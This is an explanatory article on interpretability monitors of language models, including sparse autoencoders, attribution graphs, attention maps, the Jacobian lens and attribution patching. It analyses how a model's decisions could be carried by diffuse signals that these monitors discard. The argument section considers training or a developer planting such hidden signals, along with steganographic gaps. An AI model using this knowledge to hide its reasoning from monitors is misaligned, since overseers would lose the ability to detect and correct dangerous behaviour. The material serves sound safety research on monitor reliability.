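# Hidden computation in diffuse signals that sparse monitors discard

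## What sparse monitors keep and what they discard

A sparse monitor reports only the largest few of a neural network's many internal quantities, or only those above a threshold. Many tools for looking inside language models work this way, since a large model produces far more numbers for each word of text than anyone could read. The discarded part is the rest of the model's internal state. This raises the question of whether a model could make a decision using information spread so thinly that every piece of it falls below the cut-off. The question matters in practice because *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous thinking among the main goals of research on network internals.

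Suppose a model approves a request if the sum of its internal contributions is positive, and refuses otherwise. Twenty contributions of −0.3 add up to −6, and another four thousand of +0.002 add up to +8. The total is +2, so the model approves. A monitor that lists only contributions larger than 0.1 in size would show just the twenty that favour refusal. Deleting each small contribution on its own would not reveal their combined effect either, because each deletion changes the total by only 0.002.

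These numbers are invented, but language models do reach answers by adding up partial ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found parallel pathways, some tracking the rough size of the sum and one tracking its last digit, that single out 95 only when combined. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, changing only the last digit. Those pathways were large enough for the researchers' tool to display. The worry is about computations that add up many more parts, each much smaller.

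### Inside a transformer

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. These numbers are called activations, though "an activation" often means a whole list of them, treated as a vector. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector for each token position. This vector is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds its own result to it. At the first layer, the vector holds little more than the token's identity. After the last layer, the model multiplies it by a fixed unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

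Each layer adds to the stream, so a word's final score is the sum of the layers' contributions, apart from a rescaling step near the end. This is why the opening example is a sum.

Two kinds of component, attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), write to the residual stream. Attention heads carry information between positions. For each pair of tokens, a head computes an attention weight, which sets how strongly one position draws on the other, and then sums vectors from earlier positions in proportion to these weights. An MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the whole residual stream at that position and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function.

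Single neurons are poor units for explanation because many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept across many neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in activation space that each correspond to one concept, and describe an activation as a combination of a few features. A monitor's dictionary is the set of directions used to describe activations. A concept spread over a thousand neurons may be a single entry in a dictionary of features, and the reverse can also happen.

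### Attention maps

An attention map uses lines or shading between tokens to show where a head's weight goes. *AttentionViz* (2023), which presents a viewer for text models and for vision models that treat image patches as tokens, covers models with 144 heads. For an image of 197 tokens, each head has 38,809 weights, so a full picture of all the heads would contain about 5.6 million.

The viewer selects which attention weights to show by rank or by threshold. When it draws attention lines over a plot of a single head, it shows the top two weights for each token. For images, it draws either the strongest connection from each patch or every connection with a weight above 0.1. Its designers also tried drawing all the weights and often got "overcrowded, inscrutable results". A similar tool in *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (2023) lets the user set the threshold by dragging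 a bar along a histogram of the weights. In the example shown, only the top 1% of lines are visible.

A fixed threshold of 0.1 can hide a head that spreads its attention widely. The weights that a head assigns from one position sum to one, so at most nine can exceed 0.1. If a head attends evenly to the 50 tokens of a coarser image, each weight is 0.02 and the viewer draws nothing, even though the head is moving as much information as any other. Each weight is also multiplied by a vector, so a small weight on a long vector can contribute more than a large weight on a short one. Sharkey and colleagues warn more generally that attention patterns can mislead.

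Dropping small values can make a monitor more accurate as well as easier to read, as it did in *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025). Given a harmful or manipulated output, this tool uses attention weights to find the passage in a long input that caused it, such as a hidden instruction telling an AI reviewer to praise a paper. It scores each passage by averaging only its K largest attention weights, on the ground that influential passages usually contain a few critical tokens and the rest is noise. On the question-answering dataset HotpotQA, its precision and recall were both 0.95, against 0.80 for an earlier method, and it took about 10 seconds per case instead of more than 100.

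In the same work, Wang and colleagues also encountered dispersion: when several passages could each have produced the output, attention divides among them and every score falls. They therefore repeat the measurement on random subsets of the input, so that these passages seldom appear together and each regains its high weight. This works for a signal that is strong whenever it stands alone, but a passage that affected the output through many faint tokens would stay faint in every subset.

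### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of features. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the common form. An encoder maps an activation $x$ to a much longer list of feature strengths $f$, and a decoder maps that list back:

$$z = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad f = \sigma(z), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

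The matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ come from training. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the columns together make up the dictionary. The cut falls in the function $\sigma$, for which there are two common choices:

$$\text{TopK: } f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{JumpReLU: } f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

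Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used TopK on activations from GPT-4, with a dictionary of 16 million features. TopK keeps only the $k$ largest feature values at each token, so a moderately strong feature is kept when few others are active and dropped when many others are stronger. JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each feature its own learned threshold $\theta_i$, so other features don't directly affect whether it is kept. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the $kB$ largest values across a batch of $B$ tokens, so a complicated token can have more features than a simple one. After training, a single fixed threshold estimated from the training runs usually replaces the batch rule, as in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

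All these rules leave few features active. One autoencoder that Engels and colleagues examined has about 16,000 features, of which roughly 60 are active on an average token.

People accept such a severe cut mainly because it reduces false alarms. The value $z_i$ is high when a feature's concept is present, but when the concept is absent it varies around a low level and is often positive. Older autoencoders used a plain ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and keeps positive ones. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives a small example in which such a feature fires about half the time when its concept is absent. Raising the cut-off stops most of this false firing, but a ReLU measures strength from the cut-off, so it then understates the strength of real activations. An activation function with a jump at the cut-off avoids this by setting values below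 the cut-off to zero and leaving values above it unchanged. Gao and colleagues also list clamping small activations to zero as a benefit of TopK, because the examples on which a feature fires are then more consistent with one another. Removing weak activations works well when they are mostly errors, but it also removes the weak activations that are real.

The training objective builds in the same preference. Rajamanoharan and colleagues minimise

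$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0,$$

where $\lVert f \rVert_0$ is the number of active features and $\lambda$ is in effect a price per feature. If the feature directions have length one and stand at right angles, reporting a feature of strength $a$ lowers the squared error by $a^2$, so the feature pays its way only when $a^2 > \lambda$. Take a signal whose squares sum to $E$ and spread it evenly over $m$ features. Each then carries $E/m$, and all of them drop out once $m$ exceeds $E/\lambda$. A signal that would clear the price a hundredfold in one direction disappears when it occupies more than a hundred. Real dictionaries have far more directions than dimensions, so the directions overlap and the sum is only a guide, but sparsity and faithfulness pull against each other in practice as well.

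The reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$, is the part of $x$ that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Engels and colleagues call the variation the autoencoder leaves unexplained "dark matter". The error contains both features that fell below the cut and structure for which the dictionary has no direction. Adding the error to $\hat{x}$ recovers $x$ exactly, but the readable list of features describes only $\hat{x}$.

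### Pruned attribution graphs

Autoencoders show which features are present at one point in a model. An attribution is an estimate of how much one component contributed, and an attribution graph is meant to show which features caused which others and, through them, the output. Ameisen and colleagues build their graphs from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reads the residual stream and predicts what the MLP layers will write, using JumpReLU features. The features active on a given prompt become nodes, and error nodes represent the gaps between what the MLPs wrote and what the transcoder predicted. With the errors added back and the attention weights held fixed, the model rebuilt with the transcoder reproduces the original output on that prompt exactly. An edge from source $s$ to target $t$ has the weight $a_s w_{s \to t}$, the strength of the source multiplied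 by the linear connection between the two.

About a hundred features are active at each token, and a short prompt can yield millions of edges. The pruning rule then selects what a person will see:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total coming into its target, so that the inputs to each node sum to one. Call the resulting matrix $A$.
2. Add up influence along paths of every length: $A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$.
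3. Score each node by its total influence on the output words, weighting each word by its probability.
4. Sort the nodes and keep them from the top down until they account for about 80% of the total influence.
5. Do the same for the edges among the surviving nodes, keeping about 98% of what remains.

Pruning cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. Ameisen and colleagues describe the thresholds as arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough for a person to interpret. A pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. For long prompts, the amount of computation also matters, so an adaptive version computes only the most influential nodes.

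Keeping the largest nodes until they reach a set share of the total influence, such as 80%, is safer than using a fixed threshold in one respect, because it limits how much influence is discarded in total. If ten thousand tiny nodes together hold half of the influence, they can't all be discarded. But the limit applies to absolute values, and a decision also depends on signs. In a simple one-step graph, the kept nodes might push a word up by 0.41 and down by 0.39, while the discarded nodes push it down by 0.20. The graph would then include 80% of the influence but show a net push of 0.02 up, when the true net push is 0.18 down.

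Some information drops out before pruning begins. Features below their JumpReLU thresholds never become nodes, and any effect they had ends up in the error nodes. Error nodes have outputs but no inputs, so a trace that reaches one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues describe a case where a user asks, in scrambled spelling, for malicious software and the model refuses. Almost every node on the scrambled words is an error node, which ruins the explanation. The graph also takes the attention weights as given. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, it shows that the model answers "B" because of a feature that fires on the correct option, but not how the model recognised that option as correct.

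### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens describes an activation by the words it disposes the model to say. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, build it from a Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each number in the final residual stream moves when each number at an earlier layer moves slightly. They average this matrix over positions, over all later positions it might affect, and over a thousand prompts, to separate a general disposition to say a word from the use of that word in one context. If $J_\ell$ is the average for layer $\ell$ and $h_\ell$ the activation there, the readout is

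$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big),$$

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step. The lens thus replaces all the layers after $\ell$ with one linear map.

The formula scores every token in the vocabulary, and information is discarded when a person sorts the scores and reads the top of the list. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), for example, reports the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. A second way of reading the lens makes the selection more explicit by rebuilding the activation from a small set of word directions. The set typically has no more than 25, because beyond about that number, adding word directions improves the fit no more than adding random ones. These directions account for at most a tenth of the variance.

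A reader can go further down the list. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) measures the probability on whole groups of words to test whether the lens can detect a model that recognises a test without saying so. This uses more of the tail, but only for words that somebody thought to include. Softmax has also already shrunk the low scores, so a word ten points below the top word has about 1/22,000 of its probability.

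The lens is also limited by its vocabulary. It has one direction per token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Gurnee and colleagues add that some abstract concepts may map to tokens diffusely, which would make them hard to read even where the model represents them as a single direction. Averaging is a further limit, since a direction that matters only in rare contexts contributes little to a mean over a thousand ordinary prompts.

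In return, the lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer and no further training, and it produces plain words. Gurnee and colleagues recommend it for flagging transcripts for review, but they do not claim that it is enough for monitoring. In their experiments, well-practised, automatic computations did not involve these word directions, and they note that the same might be true of a misbehaviour reinforced often enough.

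### The argument in five premises

That monitors leave things out does not yet show that a model could hide a decision in what they leave out. The full argument has five premises:

1. Sparse monitors discard part of a model's internal state.
2. What they discard can affect the model's decisions.
3. Tests that a monitor could afford to run would miss a signal in the discarded part.
4. A network can compute with such a signal.
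5. Training would put such a signal there, or a developer would.

The conclusion follows only if all the conditions hold for the same signal. The portion of the discarded part that steers decisions must also be the portion that goes undetected.

The rules above already establish the first premise, leaving open only how much is discarded. The second is less certain, because the discarded part might be mostly noise that later layers ignore. Its size is a poor guide to whether they use it. Ablation tests this directly by removing one or more components and measuring the effect on the output. When a signal is spread thinly, its components need to be removed as a group, as the four thousand contributions in the opening example show.

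Much of the dispute is about the third premise. A signal that no top-k list displays may still be easy to find, since a monitor can also read the whole activation, for instance by summing the squares of all its components or by training a detector on it. For the premise to hold, the signal must be faint in each component and must also stay hidden when a test pools the components and when the same model is observed many thousands of times.

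A network can easily collect a diffuse signal, because every neuron takes a weighted sum over the whole residual stream. But a neuron that collects four thousand small contributions produces one large value, which a monitor watching that neuron could report. The fourth premise concerns whether a network can carry out several steps in a row and reach its output without producing such a large value along the way.

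The last premise could be true for several reasons. Ordinary training might scatter information as an unintended by-product. Training that penalises whatever a monitor displays might push the same computation into signals the monitor doesn't display. A developer who controls the weights might also place a signal there deliberately, and would then know its pattern, which would not be available to the monitor.

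## What "diffuse" and "decision-relevant" mean

A diffuse signal is spread across many components of a given dictionary, with each component's share below the monitor's threshold. A decision-relevant signal affects what the model does. Researchers can measure each property in several ways, which can give different results for the same signal.

### Measures of diffuseness

Write a signal as a vector $v$ with $N$ components, and call the sum of their squares its energy. The simplest measure is the share of this energy in the $k$ largest components:

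$$T_k(v) = \frac{v_{(1)}^2 + \dots + v_{(k)}^2}{v_1^2 + \dots + v_N^2},$$

where $v_{(1)}$ is the component of largest absolute size, $v_{(2)}$ the next largest, and so on. *Route-Induced Density and Stability (RIDE)* (2026) applies it to the hidden states of language models, with $k$ equal to a tenth of $N$. For a monitor that displays $k$ components, $1 - T_k$ is the share of the signal's energy that it discards.

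The participation ratio doesn't require a choice of $k$:

$$P(v) = \frac{\left(\sum_i v_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^4}.$$

The participation ratio $P$ gives a rough count of the components that share the energy. Physicists use it to tell whether a wave is confined to a single site ($P = 1$) or has the same amplitude at all $N$ sites ($P = N$), as in *Localized and delocalized modes on random geometric graphs in 1D* (2025). A vector of independent, normally distributed random numbers has a participation ratio of about $N/3$. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) reports this value for the direction in which small disturbances grow fastest in a random network.

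*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) tested the common sparsity measures against six criteria, and only the Gini index met them all. One criterion is that a measure should stay the same when every entry is duplicated. But a count of the components that carry a signal should double in that case, as the participation ratio does.

Either measure can mislead when applied to a whole activation instead of to the signal. In the opening example, twenty contributions of −0.3 opposed four thousand of +0.002. Together they have a participation ratio of about 20, and the top twenty hold 99% of the energy, yet the small ones determine the outcome. This is because energy is the sum of the squared contributions, while the decision depends on the sum of the contributions themselves. Measured alone, the small contributions have a participation ratio of 4,000.

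This problem is worse in language models because a few coordinates reach very large values, called massive activations. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) describes them by how strongly they concentrate the energy. If one coordinate has size 100 and 4,095 others have size 1, the participation ratio is about 2. It is therefore better to isolate the signal before computing the ratio, for example by subtracting the average activation when the model refuses from the average when it approves.

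### Dependence on the dictionary

The squared coordinates of a random unit vector in 4,096 dimensions sum to one, so a typical coordinate has size $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$, or about 0.016. The largest will be around 0.06, and the sixty largest together contribute about 11% of that sum. A signal along this direction is diffuse in neuron coordinates, with a participation ratio near 1,365.

A linear probe is a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates, with weights trained to predict some property. If the weights match the random direction, a signal of strength 5 gives a reading of 5, even though it moves a typical neuron by only 0.08. In a dictionary that has this direction as an entry, the same signal has a participation ratio of 1. Conversely, rotating the axes at random would spread a signal in one neuron over thousands of coordinates. Rotation preserves the signal's total energy and changes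 only how it is divided among the coordinates.

Any signal with a fixed direction is therefore concentrated in a dictionary that contains that direction, but in practice the monitor's dictionary may not contain it. A signal whose direction changes from prompt to prompt would have no single matching entry in any dictionary.

Neurons might still be a natural dictionary if features tended to align with them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explains that the nonlinear function in an MLP acts on each neuron separately, which makes features more likely to align with neurons. The residual stream has no such function, so features can point in any direction. Consistent with this, *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that the residual streams of independently trained models differ by what looks like a random rotation. A sparse autoencoder trained on one model failed on another until a single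 rotation aligned the two.

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, found a small departure from this picture. They matched each unit of one model to the best-correlated axis of another, using 627 sentences, and then repeated the test after rotating the axes at random. Across 12 pairs of models, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with rotated ones. The correlation was higher with the original axes in every pair, and those axes also matched linguistic features better. The two results are compatible if the axes of the residual stream are mostly arbitrary, with a slight preference for some directions.

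Most concepts in the residual stream will thus look diffuse in neuron coordinates, and this spread is no sign of concealment.

### Superposed, redundant, low-variance and encrypted signals

Features in real models are often both superposed and diffuse, but a feature can be one without the other. Features in superposition share dimensions, though they may share only a few. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions lie 120 degrees apart. A probe for one then reads −0.5 on each of the others, but none of the three occupies more than two coordinates. A feature with equal weight on 4,096 neurons is diffuse in those neurons even if the model represents nothing else.

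Redundancy is easy to confuse with diffuseness. Suppose 101 neurons each hold a full copy of a yes-or-no answer and the output follows the majority. Deleting any one neuron doesn't change the output, just as with a diffuse signal, but a monitor can read the answer from any single neuron. As the copies become less reliable, the signal becomes diffuse as well as redundant. If 10,001 neurons are each right 51% of the time and err independently, one neuron is barely better than chance, while the majority is right about 98% of the time.

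A low-variance signal changes little compared with the rest of the activation, but it may be confined to a single neuron. For example, a neuron might switch between 0 and 0.01 while its neighbours vary by about 1. If a later weight multiplies the neuron's value by 500, the switch changes the output by 5. A tool that ranks neurons by variance would discard this neuron, even though the signal is entirely concentrated in it (a participation ratio of 1).

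A diffuse signal can also have high variance. If a signal spends half its time at 0 and half at 30 along the random direction above, and each neuron has independent noise of variance 1, the signal moves a typical neuron by only 0.47, less than the noise does. But the signal's variance along its own direction is 225, so principal component analysis, which ranks directions by variance, would put this one first.

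Encryption hides a signal's meaning, however large its components are. Suppose one neuron is +1 or −1 at random, and a second equals the first multiplied by the message, which is also +1 or −1. A sparse monitor would display both neurons at full strength, but neither neuron alone carries information about the message, and no weighted sum of the two predicts it. Multiplying the two values recovers the message exactly. A diffuse signal along a fixed direction, by contrast, needs no decryption. A secret direction works a little like a key, but a linear probe can estimate it from enough labelled examples.

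### Relevance as causal effect

The most direct way to test relevance is to change the signal and see what happens to the output. Activation patching runs a model on a prompt $x$ but gives some components the values they had on a contrasting prompt $x'$. If $F$ is an output score, such as the difference in logits between "approve" and "refuse", the effect of patching a set of components $S$ is

$$I(S) = F(x;\, S \leftarrow x') - F(x).$$

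Ablation to zero or to an average value has the same form but uses a different replacement. A set is decision-relevant in this sense if its joint effect is large enough to reverse the model's choice, even if each member has only a small effect alone.

The result depends on what replaces the components' original values. Suppose four thousand components together add 5 to the logit for "approve" on every prompt. Setting them to zero may reverse many decisions, but patching in their values from another prompt changes none, because those values also add 5.

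Effects also vary from prompt to prompt. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effects of connections between components in GPT-2, a small model. On a task about which of two people receives an object, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. When they used a fast approximation, it often exceeded the mean. A measurement on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a component never matters.

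Later layers can also compensate for a change. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note in *AtP* that patching a component then shows a smaller effect than its direct contribution to the output would suggest. A small effect may mean that the model had a backup, as with the redundant neurons above.

### Relevance as usable information

The second definition asks how much better a reader can predict a decision after seeing the signal. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, describe a reader by a family $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction rules that it can apply. The lowest average log loss it can reach when predicting $Y$ from $X$ is

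$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big],$$

where $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that rule $f$ gives to the true outcome. The usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the improvement over predicting without $X$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule, this equals Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Real readers can use only some of these rules, so they may get much less information. Xu and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher. With unlimited computation, anyone who knows the public key could recover the text, so the encrypted version has as much Shannon information about the topic as the original. But a language model or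 a person reading the encrypted version would get almost none of it.

The two neurons that encode a message by multiplication together hold one bit of Shannon information about it. A reader that can form weighted sums gets zero bits unless it can also multiply, in which case it gets the full bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about neural representations in general, which can have high total information but low usable information when the encoding is highly nonlinear.

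Diffuseness also restricts which readers can recover a decision. Suppose a decision shifts each of 4,096 neurons by 0.0625, up or down in a fixed pattern, and the opposite decision reverses every shift. Each neuron also has independent noise with standard deviation 1. From the same activations, a reader of one neuron identifies the decision correctly 52.5% of the time, a reader of sixty neurons 69% of the time, and a reader that combines all 4,096 using the pattern more than 99.99% of the time.

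Processing cannot increase Shannon information, but it can increase usable information, as decryption does. A layer of a model may therefore make a signal readable to a monitor that could not use it at an earlier layer. $\mathcal{V}$-information is also easier to estimate than Shannon information in high dimensions. For simple families such as bounded linear readers, Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples.

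A monitor usually has some information already, and its operators may care about accuracy more than log loss. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, generalise the measure to cover both points:

$$I^{u}_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y \mid X) = \sup_{d \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\,[u(Y, d[X, Z])] - \sup_{d \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\,[u(Y, d[X])].$$

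Here $u$ is any score for a decision $d$, such as one point for a correct answer. By this measure, a document $Z$ in French has no value to readers who know only English. For a sparse monitor, $X$ could be what it reports, $Z$ what it discards, and $Y$ the model's decision. The formula then gives how much the monitor would gain from also reading $Z$. Anwar and colleagues call the difference between two readers' gains the steganographic gap.

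A signal can meet one definition of relevance without meeting the other. A probe may predict a decision from information that later layers never use, so ablating that information changes nothing. The constant push of 5 logits has a causal effect when ablated to zero, but it gives no information because it never varies. The worry about hidden decisions applies only to a signal that has a large joint effect and that later layers can use, but that is almost useless to the monitor.

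### How small effects add up

In a choice between two answers, the probability of the first depends on the difference $\Delta$ between their logits:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}.$$

A component that adds 0.001 to $\Delta$ moves an even choice from 50% to 50.025%. In a coherent sum, 5,000 such components all push the same way, adding 5 logits and raising the probability to 99.3%. In an incoherent sum, each component is equally likely to push either way, so the typical total is $0.001 \times \sqrt{5000}$, or about 0.07 logits, and the probability moves by less than two percentage points. A typical total of 5 logits would then take 25 million components.

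The components can shift the choice even if they don't all push the same way. If 60% of the 5,000 components push toward one answer and 40% toward the other, the net push is 1 logit, which raises the first answer's probability from 50% to 73%. The effect also depends on the existing margin between the answers. If one answer already leads by 10 logits, it would still lead after a push of 5 logits toward the other.

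The contributions need to have the same sign. Each contribution is an activation multiplied by the weight that reads it, so a negative activation with a negative weight makes a positive contribution. The activations can look like random noise even when every contribution has the same sign.

A coherent signal also needs little energy. The 5,000 contributions of 0.001 add up to 5 logits if their signs agree, yet their total energy is only 0.005. A single contribution with that energy would be about 0.07 logits, roughly 70 times smaller. A signal with a small share of the total energy can therefore still have a large effect.

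### Attribution patching and its false negatives

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every component. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neurons to test on a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, because each neuron counts once per token position. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate based on gradients, which record how fast the output score changes as each activation changes. For a component with activation $a$ on the original prompt and $a'$ on the contrasting one, the estimate is

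$$\hat{I} = (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial a}.$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every component at once. The estimate assumes that the output changes at a constant rate from $a$ to $a'$, which can make an important component look unimportant.

One cause is saturation. Suppose a head attends to one of two tokens and the difference in their scores is 10, so the first gets a weight of 0.99995. At that point the weight barely changes with the difference, with a slope of about 0.000045. If patching changes the difference from 10 to −2, the linear estimate of the drop in weight is about 0.0005, but the real drop is 0.88.

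The other cause is cancellation. A component may raise the score directly by 1.00 and lower it by 0.95 through later layers, for a net effect of 0.05. If the gradient overstates the decrease by 5%, the estimate falls to 0.0025, one-twentieth of the true value.

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues proposed an improved version, AtP\*. To handle saturation, it recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for what follows. To handle cancellation, it repeats the backward pass with one layer's gradients removed each time, so that opposing paths no longer offset each other in every estimate. In tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, AtP\* produced fewer false negatives.

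AtP\* can still miss components, so the same work includes a diagnostic:

1. Rank all components by their AtP\* estimates and set aside the top ones, for example the first 1,024.
2. Patch many random subsets of the remaining components and record the effect of each subset.
3. For each component, compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average for those that don't. The difference estimates its own effect.
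4. Find the smallest threshold $\theta$ for which a statistical test can rule out, at a chosen confidence, that any remaining component has an effect larger than $\theta$.

This bound is useful for finding a few important components, which was the aim. Kramár and colleagues point to many case studies in which small parts of a model drive complex behaviour. The bound is much weaker for a diffuse signal. If $\theta$ is 0.001 logits, 5,000 missed components could each stay within it and together add 5 logits. With 2.7 billion neurons, even a bound of one millionth of a logit per neuron would allow a total of 2,700 logits.

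The comparison in step 3 also cancels the joint effect. Suppose the remaining components have a joint effect of 5 logits and each subset contains a tenth of them. Nearly every subset then has an effect of about 0.5 logits, whether or not it contains the component under test, and the subtraction removes it. The raw average over subsets still reveals the joint effect, so ablating components in groups can find effects that the single-component bound misses.

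Even multiplying $\theta$ by the number of components doesn't reliably bound their combined effect. The diagnostic assumes that the effect of a set is roughly the sum of its members' effects. This assumption fails for the 101 redundant neurons, because patching any one alone has no effect, but patching all of them reverses the answer.

### The second-order correction of 2026

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error in attribution patching to the way the rest of the network responds to a patch. They correct for this with the curvature of the output score, meaning how its gradient itself changes. If $\delta = a' - a$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $F$, the corrected estimate is

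$$\hat{I}_2 = \nabla F \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\mathsf{T}} H \delta.$$

The calculation needs only the product $H\delta$, which takes one additional backward pass, so it never builds the full matrix. The correction can overshoot for large patches, so a second version divides the patch into several steps and corrects each one.

Zhang and Wang measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The one-step correction reduced it in 13 of 14 combinations of model and task. These five show how much the benefit varied:

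| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, predicting a later year | 7.41% | 0.62% | not reported |
| GPT-2, choosing between two names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing between two names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing between two names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Gemma-2-9B, recalling facts | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% |

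A single step overshot in Pythia-410M. On factual recall, the correction made little difference and left large errors. In GPT-2, it moved one attention head from 27th to 12th in the ranking, but the head's true rank was 7th.

These numbers concern the largest effects, but a diffuse signal consists of small ones. The correction also treats each component separately. Patching many together adds a term $\delta_i^{\mathsf{T}} H_{ij} \delta_j$ for each pair. Zhang and Wang don't measure these terms because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of components. A group of 5,000 components has about 12.5 million pairs. If each pair added a millionth of a logit in the same direction, the interactions would total 12.5 logits, more than the 5 logits from the components themselves. Patching the whole group in one run would measure the combined effect, including interactions, but someone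 would first have to choose the right group.

Small estimation errors can add up in the same way. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors for many components have the same sign on a single prompt. They measure a small sample of components exactly and shift the other estimates by the sample's median error. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error per neuron by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. For a layer of 14,336 neurons, errors of 0.0005 logits each would total about 7 logits if they all had the same sign, but only about 0.06 if their signs were random. Zhang and colleagues caution that accurate estimates for individual components do not imply an accurate account of what those components do together.

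## What the discarded part of real models contains

The discarded part makes up from about a tenth to more than nine-tenths of the activity a monitor describes, depending on the monitor. Researchers have studied it by predicting it from the activation, deleting it, and swapping it between concepts. Their results mainly concern the second premise, that what monitors discard can affect a model's decisions.

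### Reconstruction errors

Engels and colleagues tested whether the errors of sparse autoencoders can be predicted from the activations, which would be impossible if the errors were random noise. They examined 329 autoencoders for Gemma 2 (with 2 and 9 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (with 8 billion). They collected about 247,000 activations from ordinary text, fitted linear predictors on 150,000 of them and tested the predictors on the rest.

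A weighted sum of the activation's coordinates accounted for 70% to 95% of the variation in the size of the error. Simpler predictors, such as the identity of the token, did much worse except in the first few layers. The direction of the error was harder to predict, but a linear map from the activation still accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder.

One mundane cause could be shrinkage. Reconstructions of Gemma's activations are about 10% too short, which leaves an error in the same direction as the activation. Shrinkage alone would give the predicted errors a cosine similarity of 1 with the activation, but the similarity was only about 0.5, so shrinkage was only part of the explanation.

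A linear map can also predict the error if the dictionary lacks a feature that the model often uses. The feature's whole contribution then ends up in the error, always along the same direction. If $B$ is the best linear map from activations to errors, each activation splits into three parts:

$$x = \hat{x} + Bx + (x - \hat{x} - Bx).$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, $Bx$ is the linear error, and the remainder is the nonlinear error. In the middle layers, at about 60 active features per token, larger dictionaries had less linear error, presumably because they contained some of the missing features. The nonlinear error there stayed about the same as dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude, although it shrank a little in some other layers. Larger and smaller autoencoders also reconstructed the same tokens poorly.

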